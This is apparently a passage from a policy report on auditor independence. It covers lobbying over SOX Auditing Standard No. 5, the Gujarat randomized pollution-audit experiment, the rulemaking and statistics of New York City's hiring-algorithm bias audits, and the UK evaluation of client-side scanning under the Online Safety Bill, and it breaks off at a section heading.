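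The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the same Act established to oversee auditors, wrote the detailed standard for this work, Auditing Standard No. 2. It took effect in 2004 and was soon unpopular. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The New Order Of SOX Compliance* lists the typical complaints: high costs, time spent on minor risks, and auditors who refused to use other people's work or rigidly tested a fixed percentage of the business. Compliance Week reported in 2007 that the standard was blamed for "excessive auditing by accounting firms". Companies were already buying the audit, so they objected to its price rather than calling it infeasible.

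The PCAOB largely agreed. In the release accompanying the replacement standard, *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), it found that the audits had improved financial reporting but had cost more than expected, and that auditors had at times done more work than an effective audit needed. Part of the problem was the wording of the old standard, which told auditors to look for weaknesses with a "more than remote" chance of letting a serious error through. Some auditors and companies took this to include much less likely errors than the PCAOB intended. The new standard uses "reasonable possibility" instead, which the PCAOB considers a clearer description of the same threshold.

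Six audit firms (the four largest, BDO Seidman and Grant Thornton) wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the replacement for the old standard. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) lists all six among those who recommended approval, some of whom wanted it quickly enough for auditors to use the new standard early. The new standard let auditors rely on knowledge from earlier audits, test fewer sites and make more use of work by the company's own staff, all of which could have reduced billable hours. The firms' support suggests that they did not always want more checking.

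This is only moderate evidence against the idea that audit firms defend every hour of mandatory work. Both regulators had announced in May 2006 that they would act on the costs, so by the summer of 2007 the firms had little to gain by resisting. The firms also kept the most valuable part, the requirement that companies buy the audit.

Some companies and professional bodies wanted the audit requirement cut further. They argued that the auditor should review only management's assessment of the controls, because a separate opinion on the controls themselves duplicated work. Alamo Group, a manufacturer, and The 100 Group of Finance Directors took this view, and the SEC names no audit firm among its supporters. The SEC rejected the proposal, reasoning that an auditor who reviewed only management's assessment might not have enough evidence to know whether it was right.

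Auditors did object to some of the work the PCAOB proposed. They were the main opponents of a requirement to document, in every audit, how the company's size and complexity had affected each part of the work, and the PCAOB dropped it. Other commenters objected to an instruction to test "only those controls that are important", because an auditor who tested one control too many would have broken the standard. The PCAOB dropped that instruction too and agreed that its standards should not set a maximum amount of work, which left anxious auditors free to keep testing too much.

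Several audit firms also praised the new standard for relying more on professional judgement. Judgement can make an audit cheaper, but it also lets the auditor decide how much work to do and charge for. America's Community Bankers and the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales doubted that auditors had enough incentive to change their methods. Banks pay for audits, so this criticism is more persuasive from the accountants' institute than from the banks' trade association.

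The regulators took the doubt seriously. The PCAOB's inspectors began to check whether audits of controls were efficient as well as effective, and the SEC told its staff to examine whether those inspections were changing auditors' behaviour. An audit firm's letter in favour of less work is some evidence of what it will do, but inspections of its audits provide more direct evidence.

According to PCAOB member Daniel Goelzer's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, some commenters thought the draft gave auditors too much flexibility and others thought it gave them too little. Support from both assessors and companies therefore did not mean they agreed on how much checking should remain.

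### Changing who pays the auditor

Studies of lobbying letters have to guess at motives because researchers can't randomly assign which audit firms depend on their clients. Researchers came close to doing this in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution control board.

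As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet an audit cost about $480 on average, while collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

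Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left 240 under the old rules as a control group. For the treatment plants, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
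- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

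Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants. The results did not affect those plants' auditors, but they let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The treatment-group figures marked "about" below combine the study's published estimates.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | about 67% |
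| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | about 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | about 5 points |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of control plants as compliant, but the re-checks found 59% over the limit. Auditors must therefore have passed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or 88%. They were even less discriminating than the imaginary industry proxy in the earlier example, which called 80% of feasible rules infeasible. Before reading an audit report, the board could have assumed a 41% chance that a plant met the limit. A passing report should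 have raised this to 44% at most.

The new system changed how individual firms reported, rather than only attracting more honest ones. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant. Direct comparisons with the re-checks suggest the same pattern for these firms, though with fewer data and less certainty. The board therefore needed to know who had hired the assessor for a particular job to judge whether to believe the report, and the assessor's reputation or professional training would have been little help.

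### Cleaner plants, and what caused the change

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most plants that broke the law before the experiment still broke it afterwards. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, because they were the plants most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The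 average reduction in pollution also depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. If the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations, though they have good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so its results don't show how much each one mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If only the fee rose, an auditor could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. Re-checks alone would still let plants hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the samples. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped when the bonuses began, so the bonuses probably had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise their introduction.

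Industry had also gone to court to have the audit requirement scrapped, arguing that the board did not act on the reports. The court refused, though the companies had a point, since the board barely used the reports because it did not trust them. The requirement was almost useless for verifying compliance, but the experiment showed that this was in large part because of how plants hired auditors. When an assessor or a company says that outside checks cannot work, the regulator should ask whether they would work if someone else paid for them.

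The reform was affordable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost around $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of around $7,300. They stress that the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions and that they counted only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. Two years may also have been too short to reveal new forms of cheating, such as auditors colluding with the colleges that checked them.

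### From honest readings to honest advice

The Gujarat experiment measured whether auditors told the truth about a plant. The auditors were not asked whether the pollution limits were achievable, so applying the results to objections against a rule is an inference.

Some of this remedy would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. A college can re-measure wastewater two weeks after an auditor does, and the regulator can pay the auditor according to how closely the two readings match. But there is no prompt way to check a claim that an entire industry will be unable to comply in three years. Re-checks are useful when the claim rests on a test that another laboratory can repeat, such as a test of how often a measuring method gives the wrong answer.

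If assessors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool, clients could not dismiss them for saying that a rule works. Assessors would still have an interest in having more audits to perform, because they would earn nothing from an audit that the regulator abolished.

The American letters concern rules, and the evidence of client influence on them is much weaker than in Gujarat. One possible reason is that a plant could buy a favourable report for itself, but a change in an accounting rule applies to every company, including those audited by rival firms. A client therefore gains less by punishing its auditor for an unwelcome letter than for an unwelcome report. Another possible reason is that the large American firms had more to fear from the courts than a small audit firm in Ahmedabad did. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The case of the English building inspectors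 also shows that assessors can bend a rule in their clients' favour when they write the guidance themselves.

Designers of payment rules for AI auditors could therefore draw on good evidence that independent selection and re-checking make audit reports more accurate. No one has tested whether these measures also make auditors more candid about the rules they audit against. An experiment could test this by asking auditors under both payment systems whether plants can meet a limit that some plants are known to meet.

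## New York City's hiring algorithm audits: how auditors and others changed the test

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was one of the first laws in the world to require independent audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. While the city was writing the rules, several auditors warned that the audits would produce misleading figures for small groups of applicants. Software vendors, employers' groups and a civil liberties organisation raised the same problem, and the final rule let auditors leave out some of those figures. The city published the comments it received, so anyone can compare what each side asked for with the final rule.

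### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules and enforces them. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, issued in April 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

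The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people. DCWP narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. For example, an employer needs an audit if a résumé score counts for 40% of a decision and two interviews count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally.

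The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, how it treats racial and ethnic groups, and how it treats combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The last comparison is called intersectional. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied, which gives the selection rate. The main result is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

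When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants.

Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit is meant to work through publicity, so a misleading ratio can harm an employer or falsely reassure applicants.

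### Why a group of four is too small

Suppose 1,000 white people apply for a job and the tool selects 500 of them. Four Pacific Islanders also apply, and the tool is perfectly fair, so each of them has the same 50% chance of being selected. The table shows what an auditor could find.

| Pacific Islanders selected | Probability | Their impact ratio | White applicants' impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
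| 0 of 4 | 6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 4 | 38% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 of 4 | 6% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The fair tool appears to disadvantage the Pacific Islanders 31% of the time. Another 31% of the time it appears to disadvantage the white applicants, because the Pacific Islanders are then the "most selected" group, which every other group is compared with. With 400 Pacific Islanders instead of four, a fair tool would give them a ratio below 0.8 less than once in 10,000 audits. Small samples also hide real bias, since a tool that selected Pacific Islanders half as often as white applicants would quite often pick two of the four and appear fair.

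DCWP's own examples have this problem. In one, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, as do two of the four Pacific Islander women. The women's impact ratio is 0.67, compared with 1.00 for the men, because one fewer woman scores above the median.

A larger example has 2,571 applicants, of whom 17 are Native American women. The tool selects seven of these women, for a ratio of 0.789. Jiahao Chen, who runs a small auditing business, pointed out in a letter in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that a naive auditor might report this ratio as a possible sign of discrimination. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio would have been 0.90.

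### Who asked for the 2% exclusion

DCWP published a first draft of the rules in September 2022, a second in December and the final version in April 2023. Several first-round comments, posted on DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), raised the problem of small samples. The audit firm Parity wrote that its own investigations had produced intersectional groups too small to give meaningful results, and that publishing those numbers could suggest discrimination without evidence of it. Another audit firm, Holistic AI, asked DCWP to be mindful of small samples. HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, complained that the draft set no minimum amount of data for an audit. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which wanted a much tougher law, noted that the draft had no "appropriate cutoffs" for groups with few or no members.

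The second draft made the problem worse by explicitly requiring auditors to calculate ratios for intersectional groups. It still had no cutoff. In January 2023 the NYCLU repeated its point. Several others joined in, including the Retail Council of New York State, the founder of the hiring-test company pymetrics, and the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), a professional body whose members design and evaluate hiring tests.

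In that round, Holistic AI wrote that federal guidance calls for this kind of analysis only for groups that make up at least 2% of the labour force. It asked DCWP to say what sample was adequate, and to give guidance on small groups or propose a better measure for them. Sapia.ai, a vendor of text-based job interviews, asked for a minimum of either 30 people or a percentage of the sample, "2% being arbitrary here". It also asked whether auditors could leave small groups out of the impact ratio, or report them without interpreting the result.

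The final rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then justify the omission and still give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. The 2% figure matches the one Holistic AI cited, but the design is closer to what Sapia.ai asked about. DCWP attributes the changes in the final rule only to "various issues raised in the comments", without crediting any commenter, and its staff could have found the federal threshold themselves.

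An audit firm asked for something like the exclusion, but it was one of many commenters, and the record does not show that its letter led to the change. Holistic AI was already preparing audits under the law for several companies, and Sapia.ai sells a tool that might do badly in such an audit. The NYCLU had no such commercial interest. It was asking for audits to cover more kinds of discrimination, so it had little reason to invent a difficulty with measuring race and sex. Its agreement is better evidence that the difficulty was real than another vendor's letter would have been, although it asked for cutoffs in general and did not endorse this one.

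DCWP did not have to trust any of them, because the objection was about arithmetic and a hostile expert could check it in a few minutes. The same was true of the objection to the ballast water limit, that testing compliance would need impossibly large samples.

### A percentage is the wrong cutoff

The exclusion does not solve the problem well, because how much chance distorts a ratio depends mainly on the number of people in the group, not on the group's share of the total. The four Pacific Islander women in the culture-fit example make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor has to calculate their ratio. In an audit of a million applications, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000 people, even though their selection rate would be very precise.

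Sapia.ai's alternative of 30 people would have been a modest improvement. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants, a group of 30 will still have a ratio below 0.8 about 10% of the time. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, noted that the audit reports would give no indication of such inaccuracy, such as 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of results compatible with the data. Chen wanted the rules to require tests of statistical significance or let auditors omit very rare groups. Confidence intervals would have worked for groups of any size without requiring a cutoff.

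Chen also raised a privacy problem that the exclusion doesn't solve. If an audit reports that a group had only one applicant and that the tool selected none, anyone who knows that person applied also knows the result. Under the final rule, the employer must publish these figures even when the auditor omits the ratio.

This requirement lets a reader recalculate any missing ratio from the published figures, so an auditor cannot completely hide a bad result by using the exclusion. BABL AI, an audit firm, had asked DCWP to require the number of applicants for scoring tools as well as selection tools, because readers need it to judge how far to trust a ratio. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil rights group, made a similar request, and the final rule includes the requirement.

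### Missing data, borrowed data and in-house auditors

Commenters agreed much less about the rest of the audit. The table summarises the main positions that members of each group took in January 2023, though not every member commented on every issue.

| Issue | Audit firms and consultants | Vendors | Employers' groups | Civil liberties groups | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Set a minimum sample or use another measure | Set a minimum sample, or drop intersectional ratios | Small comparisons are not useful | Cutoffs are missing | Ratio optional below 2% |
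| Applicants of unknown race or sex | May auditors infer it? | May auditors infer it? | Add an "unknown" category | – | Publish the number of unknowns |
| Data from other employers | May be irrelevant to the job | Allow it, to avoid duplicate audits | Allow it more freely | Use only to supplement the employer's own | Allowed, usually if the employer contributes its own |
| Test data | Could be rigged | Make it the default | Allow it more freely | Define it more tightly | Only if real data are insufficient |
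| In-house auditors | Ban them | Allow them | Allow them | Ban them | Banned |

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. BSA, a trade association for software companies, gave the example of an employer with 1,000 applicants, 750 of whom disclose this information, and called the resulting audit "statistically meaningless". That is an exaggeration, because 750 people is a large sample, but the results could be biased if the missing 250 differ from the rest. Chen had warned in the first round that refusals are not random, since people are more likely to withhold information that carries a stigma. Readers can learn from the published number of unknowns how much data is missing, but not whether the tool treated those people worse.

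Some vendors and auditors asked whether they could infer missing race data from surnames and addresses. Parity objected that this works only in racially uniform neighbourhoods, and that a New York postcode may have as many Black John Smiths as white ones. The text of the final rule does not settle whether such inference is allowed.

Pooling data from several employers gives auditors more data on small groups, but it can also hide bias. Parity described a tool that is fair to nurses but discriminates against engineers, so the good results offset the bad ones. Resolution Economics, a consultancy that advises employers on these tools, imagined a company that had never used a tool and wanted to hire truck drivers with it. The company could rely on an audit based on applicants for nursing and air traffic control jobs. The payroll company ADP defended pooling because separate audits would burden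 small employers, and DCWP kept it. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data, but the rule doesn't require the auditor to report that employer's results separately.

Vendors also wanted to use test data, meaning any data not collected while employers were using the tool. Workday, which sells personnel software, reasonably argued that its contracts and the law limit when it can use its customers' data. But Resolution Economics warned that a company could fabricate test data to make a biased tool look fair. DCWP allows test data only when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit", and the summary must explain where the test data came from. The rule does not define that phrase, and statistical significance normally describes a result rather than an audit, so in practice the auditor has to decide whether there is enough real data.

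The dispute over in-house auditors was the only one in which companies called a requirement infeasible because there were too few assessors. The first draft let a company's own staff do the audit if they had not helped to develop or use the tool. The second excluded anyone who worked for, or had a financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that used the tool. BSA replied that requiring outside audits was "not a feasible or optimal approach". The job site Indeed estimated, without giving a source, that the United States had about 200 qualified professionals, and it predicted a "tremendous audit backlog". TechNet, an association of technology companies, expected that businesses would have to turn off their tools in the city.

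BABL AI and Resolution Economics welcomed the ban on in-house auditors, which DCWP kept. They knew their own capacity better than Indeed did, but they also stood to gain the work. The Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, said the ban would be "a boon to individuals holding themselves out as auditors". Each side argued for its own commercial interest, so both views are weak evidence.

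The companies had a better argument about quality. Several pointed out that AI auditors had no professional body and no agreed standards, and BSA added that companies could shop around for an auditor whose methods they liked. These are good reasons to set standards for auditors rather than let companies audit themselves, but the final rule sets no professional standards.

It also lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. Chen noted that the ban on financial interests, read literally, might exclude any auditor who hoped for repeat business, and asked DCWP to clarify it. He also warned that a contract could restrict which tests an auditor ran or require the client's approval before publication. The final rule's definition of independence doesn't mention fees or such contracts.

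### Objections that DCWP did not accept

DCWP kept the median test for scoring tools even though groups with different interests agreed in opposing it. The test compares how often each group scores above the median, but employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates perfect equality. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

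Holistic AI sent DCWP graphs of this problem. Indeed made the same criticism, as did Credo AI, which sells AI compliance software and suggested also reporting the ratio at the 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles. SIOP said that the median measure did not appear in authoritative texts on the subject. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, called it "untested and unproven". DCWP kept the measure anyway. TruEra, which makes software for testing AI models, was the only technical company to support it, having recommended it in October 2022 as a replacement for the average scores in the first draft.

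An even wider group criticised the definition of a covered tool. The City Council had written the law to cover software that would "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's definition emphasises which criterion weighs most, so it excludes much of the software that assists human judgement. BABL AI said that employers very rarely use tools in the ways the definition describes. Cathy O'Neil of the audit firm ORCAA wrote that even a "thumb on the scale" could make hiring very unfair. The NYCLU observed that an employer could use two automated tools, weight them equally and avoid auditing either. Two council members who supported the law also objected to the definition.

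Audit firms earn more from a broad definition, so their view alone would deserve some suspicion. But the founder of pymetrics, whose products would have needed audits, also thought the draft definition was too narrow, and predicted that under it "there will be no bias audits conducted in New York City". TechNet and a client of the law firm Gibson Dunn wanted an even narrower definition, and DCWP kept the draft definition almost unchanged.

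It did accept a smaller point about scope. The second draft counted software as machine learning only if its developer had refined it in certain ways, for example by cross-validation, a standard check on whether a model works on new data. HireVue pointed out that a vendor could escape the law by skipping this good practice. Oswald made the same argument, and the final rule omits the condition. HireVue's advice was correct, though it was partly in the company's own interest, because a wider law would also cover its less careful competitors.

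### What employers and auditors did next

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They found that it left important terms unclear, including which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, vendors and employers settled these questions among themselves, much as English building inspectors had done with the rule on combustible walls. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, as several of them had predicted in their comments.

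For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not use such tools and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with bad results had good reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, and so not to publish. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues' 2025 study of the published audits has the same limitation, since the audits that employers chose to publish may look better than the rest.

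Critics of the definition had predicted roughly these results, although pymetrics' founder was wrong that there would be no audits at all. So few employers published audits that the prediction of a backlog was never properly tested.

Weak enforcement may also help explain the low numbers. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office released a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law. DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some employers may therefore have stayed silent because the law did not cover their tools, and others because they did not expect anyone to check.

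## Scanning encrypted messages in the UK: academic evaluators against a government aim

Some of the auditors who criticised New York's draft rules were already working for companies that would have to comply with them. In Britain, the government rather than the messaging companies asked a group of academics in 2022 to evaluate software for scanning private messages. The government had also paid for the software. Yet the academics' main conclusion suited WhatsApp, Signal and other services that were fighting a law that would let a regulator order them to scan messages.

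### What scanning would do

With end-to-end encryption, only the apps of the sender and the intended recipient can read a message, as Ropes & Gray's *Messaging apps call for re-evaluation of the Online Safety Bill* explains. This protects users from criminals and from the company that carries the message, but it also stops the company from checking for pictures of child sexual abuse.

The British government worried that encryption would deprive it of a major source of evidence. Technology companies identified and reported 21.4 million instances of child sexual abuse worldwide in one year, according to *Safety Tech Challenge Fund*, a page by DCMS, the government department then responsible for online safety. The total does not show how many reports came from private messages, so it gives only a rough idea of what encryption might hide.

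According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Experts Raise Major Concerns With Online Safety Bill*, a company could detect the material either by building a weakness, or "backdoor", into the encryption or by scanning messages on the user's device, which is called client-side scanning. Imperial College London's *Tech mandated via Online Safety Bill 'could turn phones into surveillance tools'* describes a design in which software on the phone computes a signature for each image before the app encrypts it, then compares the signature with an official database of known illegal images. If the software finds a match, it reports the image and shares it, unencrypted, with crime agencies.

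Matching finds only images that someone has already catalogued. To find new ones, the software needs a classifier, a program trained to recognise abuse, and classifiers make more mistakes than matching does. Even a low error rate is a serious problem when nearly every message is innocent. Suppose people send a billion images a day, 1,000 of them illegal, and the software catches 90% of those. If it also flags one lawful image in a thousand, the police receive 900 correct reports and about a million false ones. If it flags only one lawful image in a billion, the number of false reports falls to about one.

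These numbers are invented, but they help explain a well-known warning by Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge. According to Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill*, automatic scanning could cause a billion false alarms a day in Europe. Only software that interprets new content could plausibly produce so many, so inaccuracy is a much stronger objection to that software than to good matching software.

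### The prototypes and their evaluators

The government launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund in September 2021 to find ways of detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without breaking end-to-end encryption. It gave five companies £85,000 each to build prototypes in five months, and offered a further £130,000 for extra features. The Fund's supporters included the Home Office, the data protection regulator and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools* by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues.

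Peersman and her colleagues evaluated the prototypes on behalf of REPHRAIN, a publicly funded university research centre on privacy and online harm. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* describes the work as, to the centre's knowledge, the first independent, public evaluation of such industry tools. The evaluators' client was therefore a government that hoped the tools would work, and the fact that they disappointed it is some evidence of their independence.

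The evaluators could still have had a non-financial bias. Prominent academics in computer security, including Anderson, had argued against scanning on devices since at least 2021, and an evaluator from that field might be reluctant to tell colleagues they were wrong. REPHRAIN took some precautions by including specialists in child protection, machine learning and law on its team, as well as security. It also published draft criteria in March 2022 and invited comments from police, industry and children's charities, though it gave them only about two weeks.

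The final list had nine criteria. Some could be measured in a laboratory, such as how often a tool is wrong, whether it works equally well for victims of different ages and ethnicities, and whether an attacker can defeat it. The evaluators also asked questions that laboratory tests could not settle. Under "human rights impact", for example, they asked whether the scanning was strictly necessary and whether less intrusive means could achieve the same aim.

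Peersman and colleagues list REPHRAIN's evidence as project descriptions, fortnightly progress reports, a risk register and review sessions with the developers. The evaluators asked how each developer measured false positives and how realistic its test data were. The answers can show whether a developer has measured accuracy properly, but REPHRAIN did not run a laboratory test, so it had no independent figure for how accurate each tool was. It published the final criteria in July 2022, ten months after the Fund's launch, so the developers had probably done much of their work before seeing them.

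The report, published in February 2023, recorded which desired measures each tool had or lacked and, where possible, gave guidance on unmet criteria. The evaluators had said in advance that they would neither endorse nor disapprove of the prototypes. Their most quoted conclusion was that, from a human rights perspective, nobody can guarantee the confidentiality of an encrypted service if software monitors everything users intend to send (REPHRAIN).

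An outsider can check that reasoning, since it depends on how scanning works. The evaluators' statements about individual tools are harder to check. Peersman and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to report such an evaluation without helping attackers or exposing commercial secrets.

### The threat to leave and the minister's statement

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act, which Parliament debated as a bill through 2023, lets the communications regulator Ofcom issue a "technology notice" that orders a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Ofcom must first consider the order necessary and proportionate. A notice can instead require the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain suitable technology.

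The technology news site DIGIT reported that WhatsApp, Signal and Element said they might leave the UK if the law compromised their encryption. Several encrypted services also published an open letter in April 2023. A threat to leave shows how much a company dislikes a rule, but is poor evidence that the rule is infeasible.

On 5 July 2023, 68 security and privacy researchers with UK affiliations published their own letter. They wrote that "technology is not a magic wand" (TechRadar, *The Online Safety Bill "undermines safety online," warn experts amid encryption blast*). They argued that reliable tools for detecting abuse images did not yet exist (Computer Weekly), and that governments or criminals could repurpose scanning software to look for other things.

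On the same day, REPHRAIN asked Parliament to consider its evaluation before voting. The Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, had claimed that the Fund showed detection was feasible. Awais Rashid, REPHRAIN's director, replied that the technology was "not fit as a solution" (University of Bristol's *Online Safety Bill undermines privacy online, say UK's top cyber security experts* (2023)).

On 6 September Lord Parkinson, the minister taking the bill through the House of Lords, said Ofcom could issue a notice "only where technically feasible" and where the technology had met minimum standards of accuracy. If no suitable technology existed, Ofcom could not require its use.

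Company pressure best explains the timing. The evaluation had been public for more than four months when REPHRAIN had to rebut the Home Secretary's claim, so it had evidently not persuaded her. One press report, quoted on the blog Pixel Envy, described the planned statement as an "eleventh-hour effort" to end the stand-off with WhatsApp and other companies. The main technical arguments also predated the evaluation.

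REPHRAIN probably affected how ministers could defend the bill. They had paid for prototypes to show that scanning could respect privacy, and the evaluators they had chosen concluded that confidentiality could not be guaranteed. A House of Commons committee cited REPHRAIN's researchers heavily in a report that August (REPHRAIN). A promise to wait for better technology is a natural response to unconvincing prototypes, but also a convenient way to end a dispute with WhatsApp without giving up the power. Nobody outside government can tell which mattered more.

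There may have been little change to take credit for. The government denied that its position had changed, and the bill had already required accreditation. The new assurance concerned technical feasibility, which the Act does not define. The legal scholars Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn later complained to Ofcom about the missing definition.

### The case that scanning is feasible

In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior government technologists at GCHQ, argued that device scanning could be made safe in many situations. Anderson, who wrote a paper in reply, describes GCHQ's case as one about child protection (Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs still considered harmful*). Three companies working together on one of the Fund's projects also claimed that scanning before encryption need not compromise privacy (Computer Weekly's *Companies propose scanning content pre-encryption to fight CSAM*).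 They hoped to sell the software, so their claim deserves less weight.

Apple's history is better evidence, because Apple had no need to please the British government. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Apple announced a system for checking images on users' devices in 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after criticism. A company with strong engineers evidently thought it could build such a system. The announcement does not show that the system would have been secure, but it makes it hard to argue that building one is technically infeasible.

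Child protection groups add that victims have privacy too, which is violated again each time someone shares a picture of their abuse. Supporters of scanning argue that nothing else can find such pictures on encrypted services. If they are right, keeping every message confidential means accepting that some abuse will go undetected, and expertise in cryptography does not settle whether that is acceptable.

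### Where the finding stops

REPHRAIN's conclusion and the campaign that followed contain several claims, with very different support.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| If software reports matches to someone else, users cannot be sure that only the recipient sees a message | It follows from the design, whatever the error rate |
| The five prototypes did not meet all the criteria | Documents and interviews with the developers |
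| No tool will be accurate and secure enough | Five small prototypes are weak evidence for this, though the general security arguments are stronger |
| The loss of confidentiality is too high a price for finding abusers | A judgement about whose interests matter more |

The first claim is sound, and it explains why both sides could claim to be telling the truth about encryption. Scanning on the phone leaves the encryption between phones untouched. But users rely on encryption to keep anyone else from seeing their messages, and a reporting system creates an exception to that.

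The size of the exception depends on the tool's design. A tool that warns the sender or blocks the picture without telling anyone would disclose far less than one that alerts the police, although it would also catch fewer offenders and someone could later alter it to send reports. REPHRAIN's conclusion is therefore strongest for tools that examine everything and report what they find.

"Cannot be guaranteed" is also a demanding standard. Phones cannot guarantee confidentiality either, since any phone can be infected with spyware, yet people still use them. Scanning differs because the government would impose the weakness on everyone. That calls for a strong justification but does not rule out a sufficient one.

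Rashid's phrase "not fit as a solution" combines the technical finding with the value judgement. It could mean that the prototypes did not do what their makers promised, which the evaluation could support. It could also mean that Parliament should not accept the effect on privacy, which the evaluators had no special authority to decide. REPHRAIN had met most of the definition of an honest broker by reporting a result that its client disliked, but by July its director was openly arguing about the bill. Pielke would not object to open advocacy, but a minister could reasonably ask which statements were based on the evaluation and which were the evaluator's own views.

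*Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024), from the Internet Society, which campaigns for encryption, makes the value judgement part of the definition of feasibility. It recommends REPHRAIN's framework and rejects device scanning as "incompatible with a safe overall finding of technical feasibility". If "feasible" includes "safe for everyone's privacy", an opponent can call scanning infeasible however well the software works. A supporter can call it feasible by counting only the error rate. The Act does not define "feasible", so the minister's promise did not settle which meaning Ofcom should use.

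### Ofcom's accuracy standards

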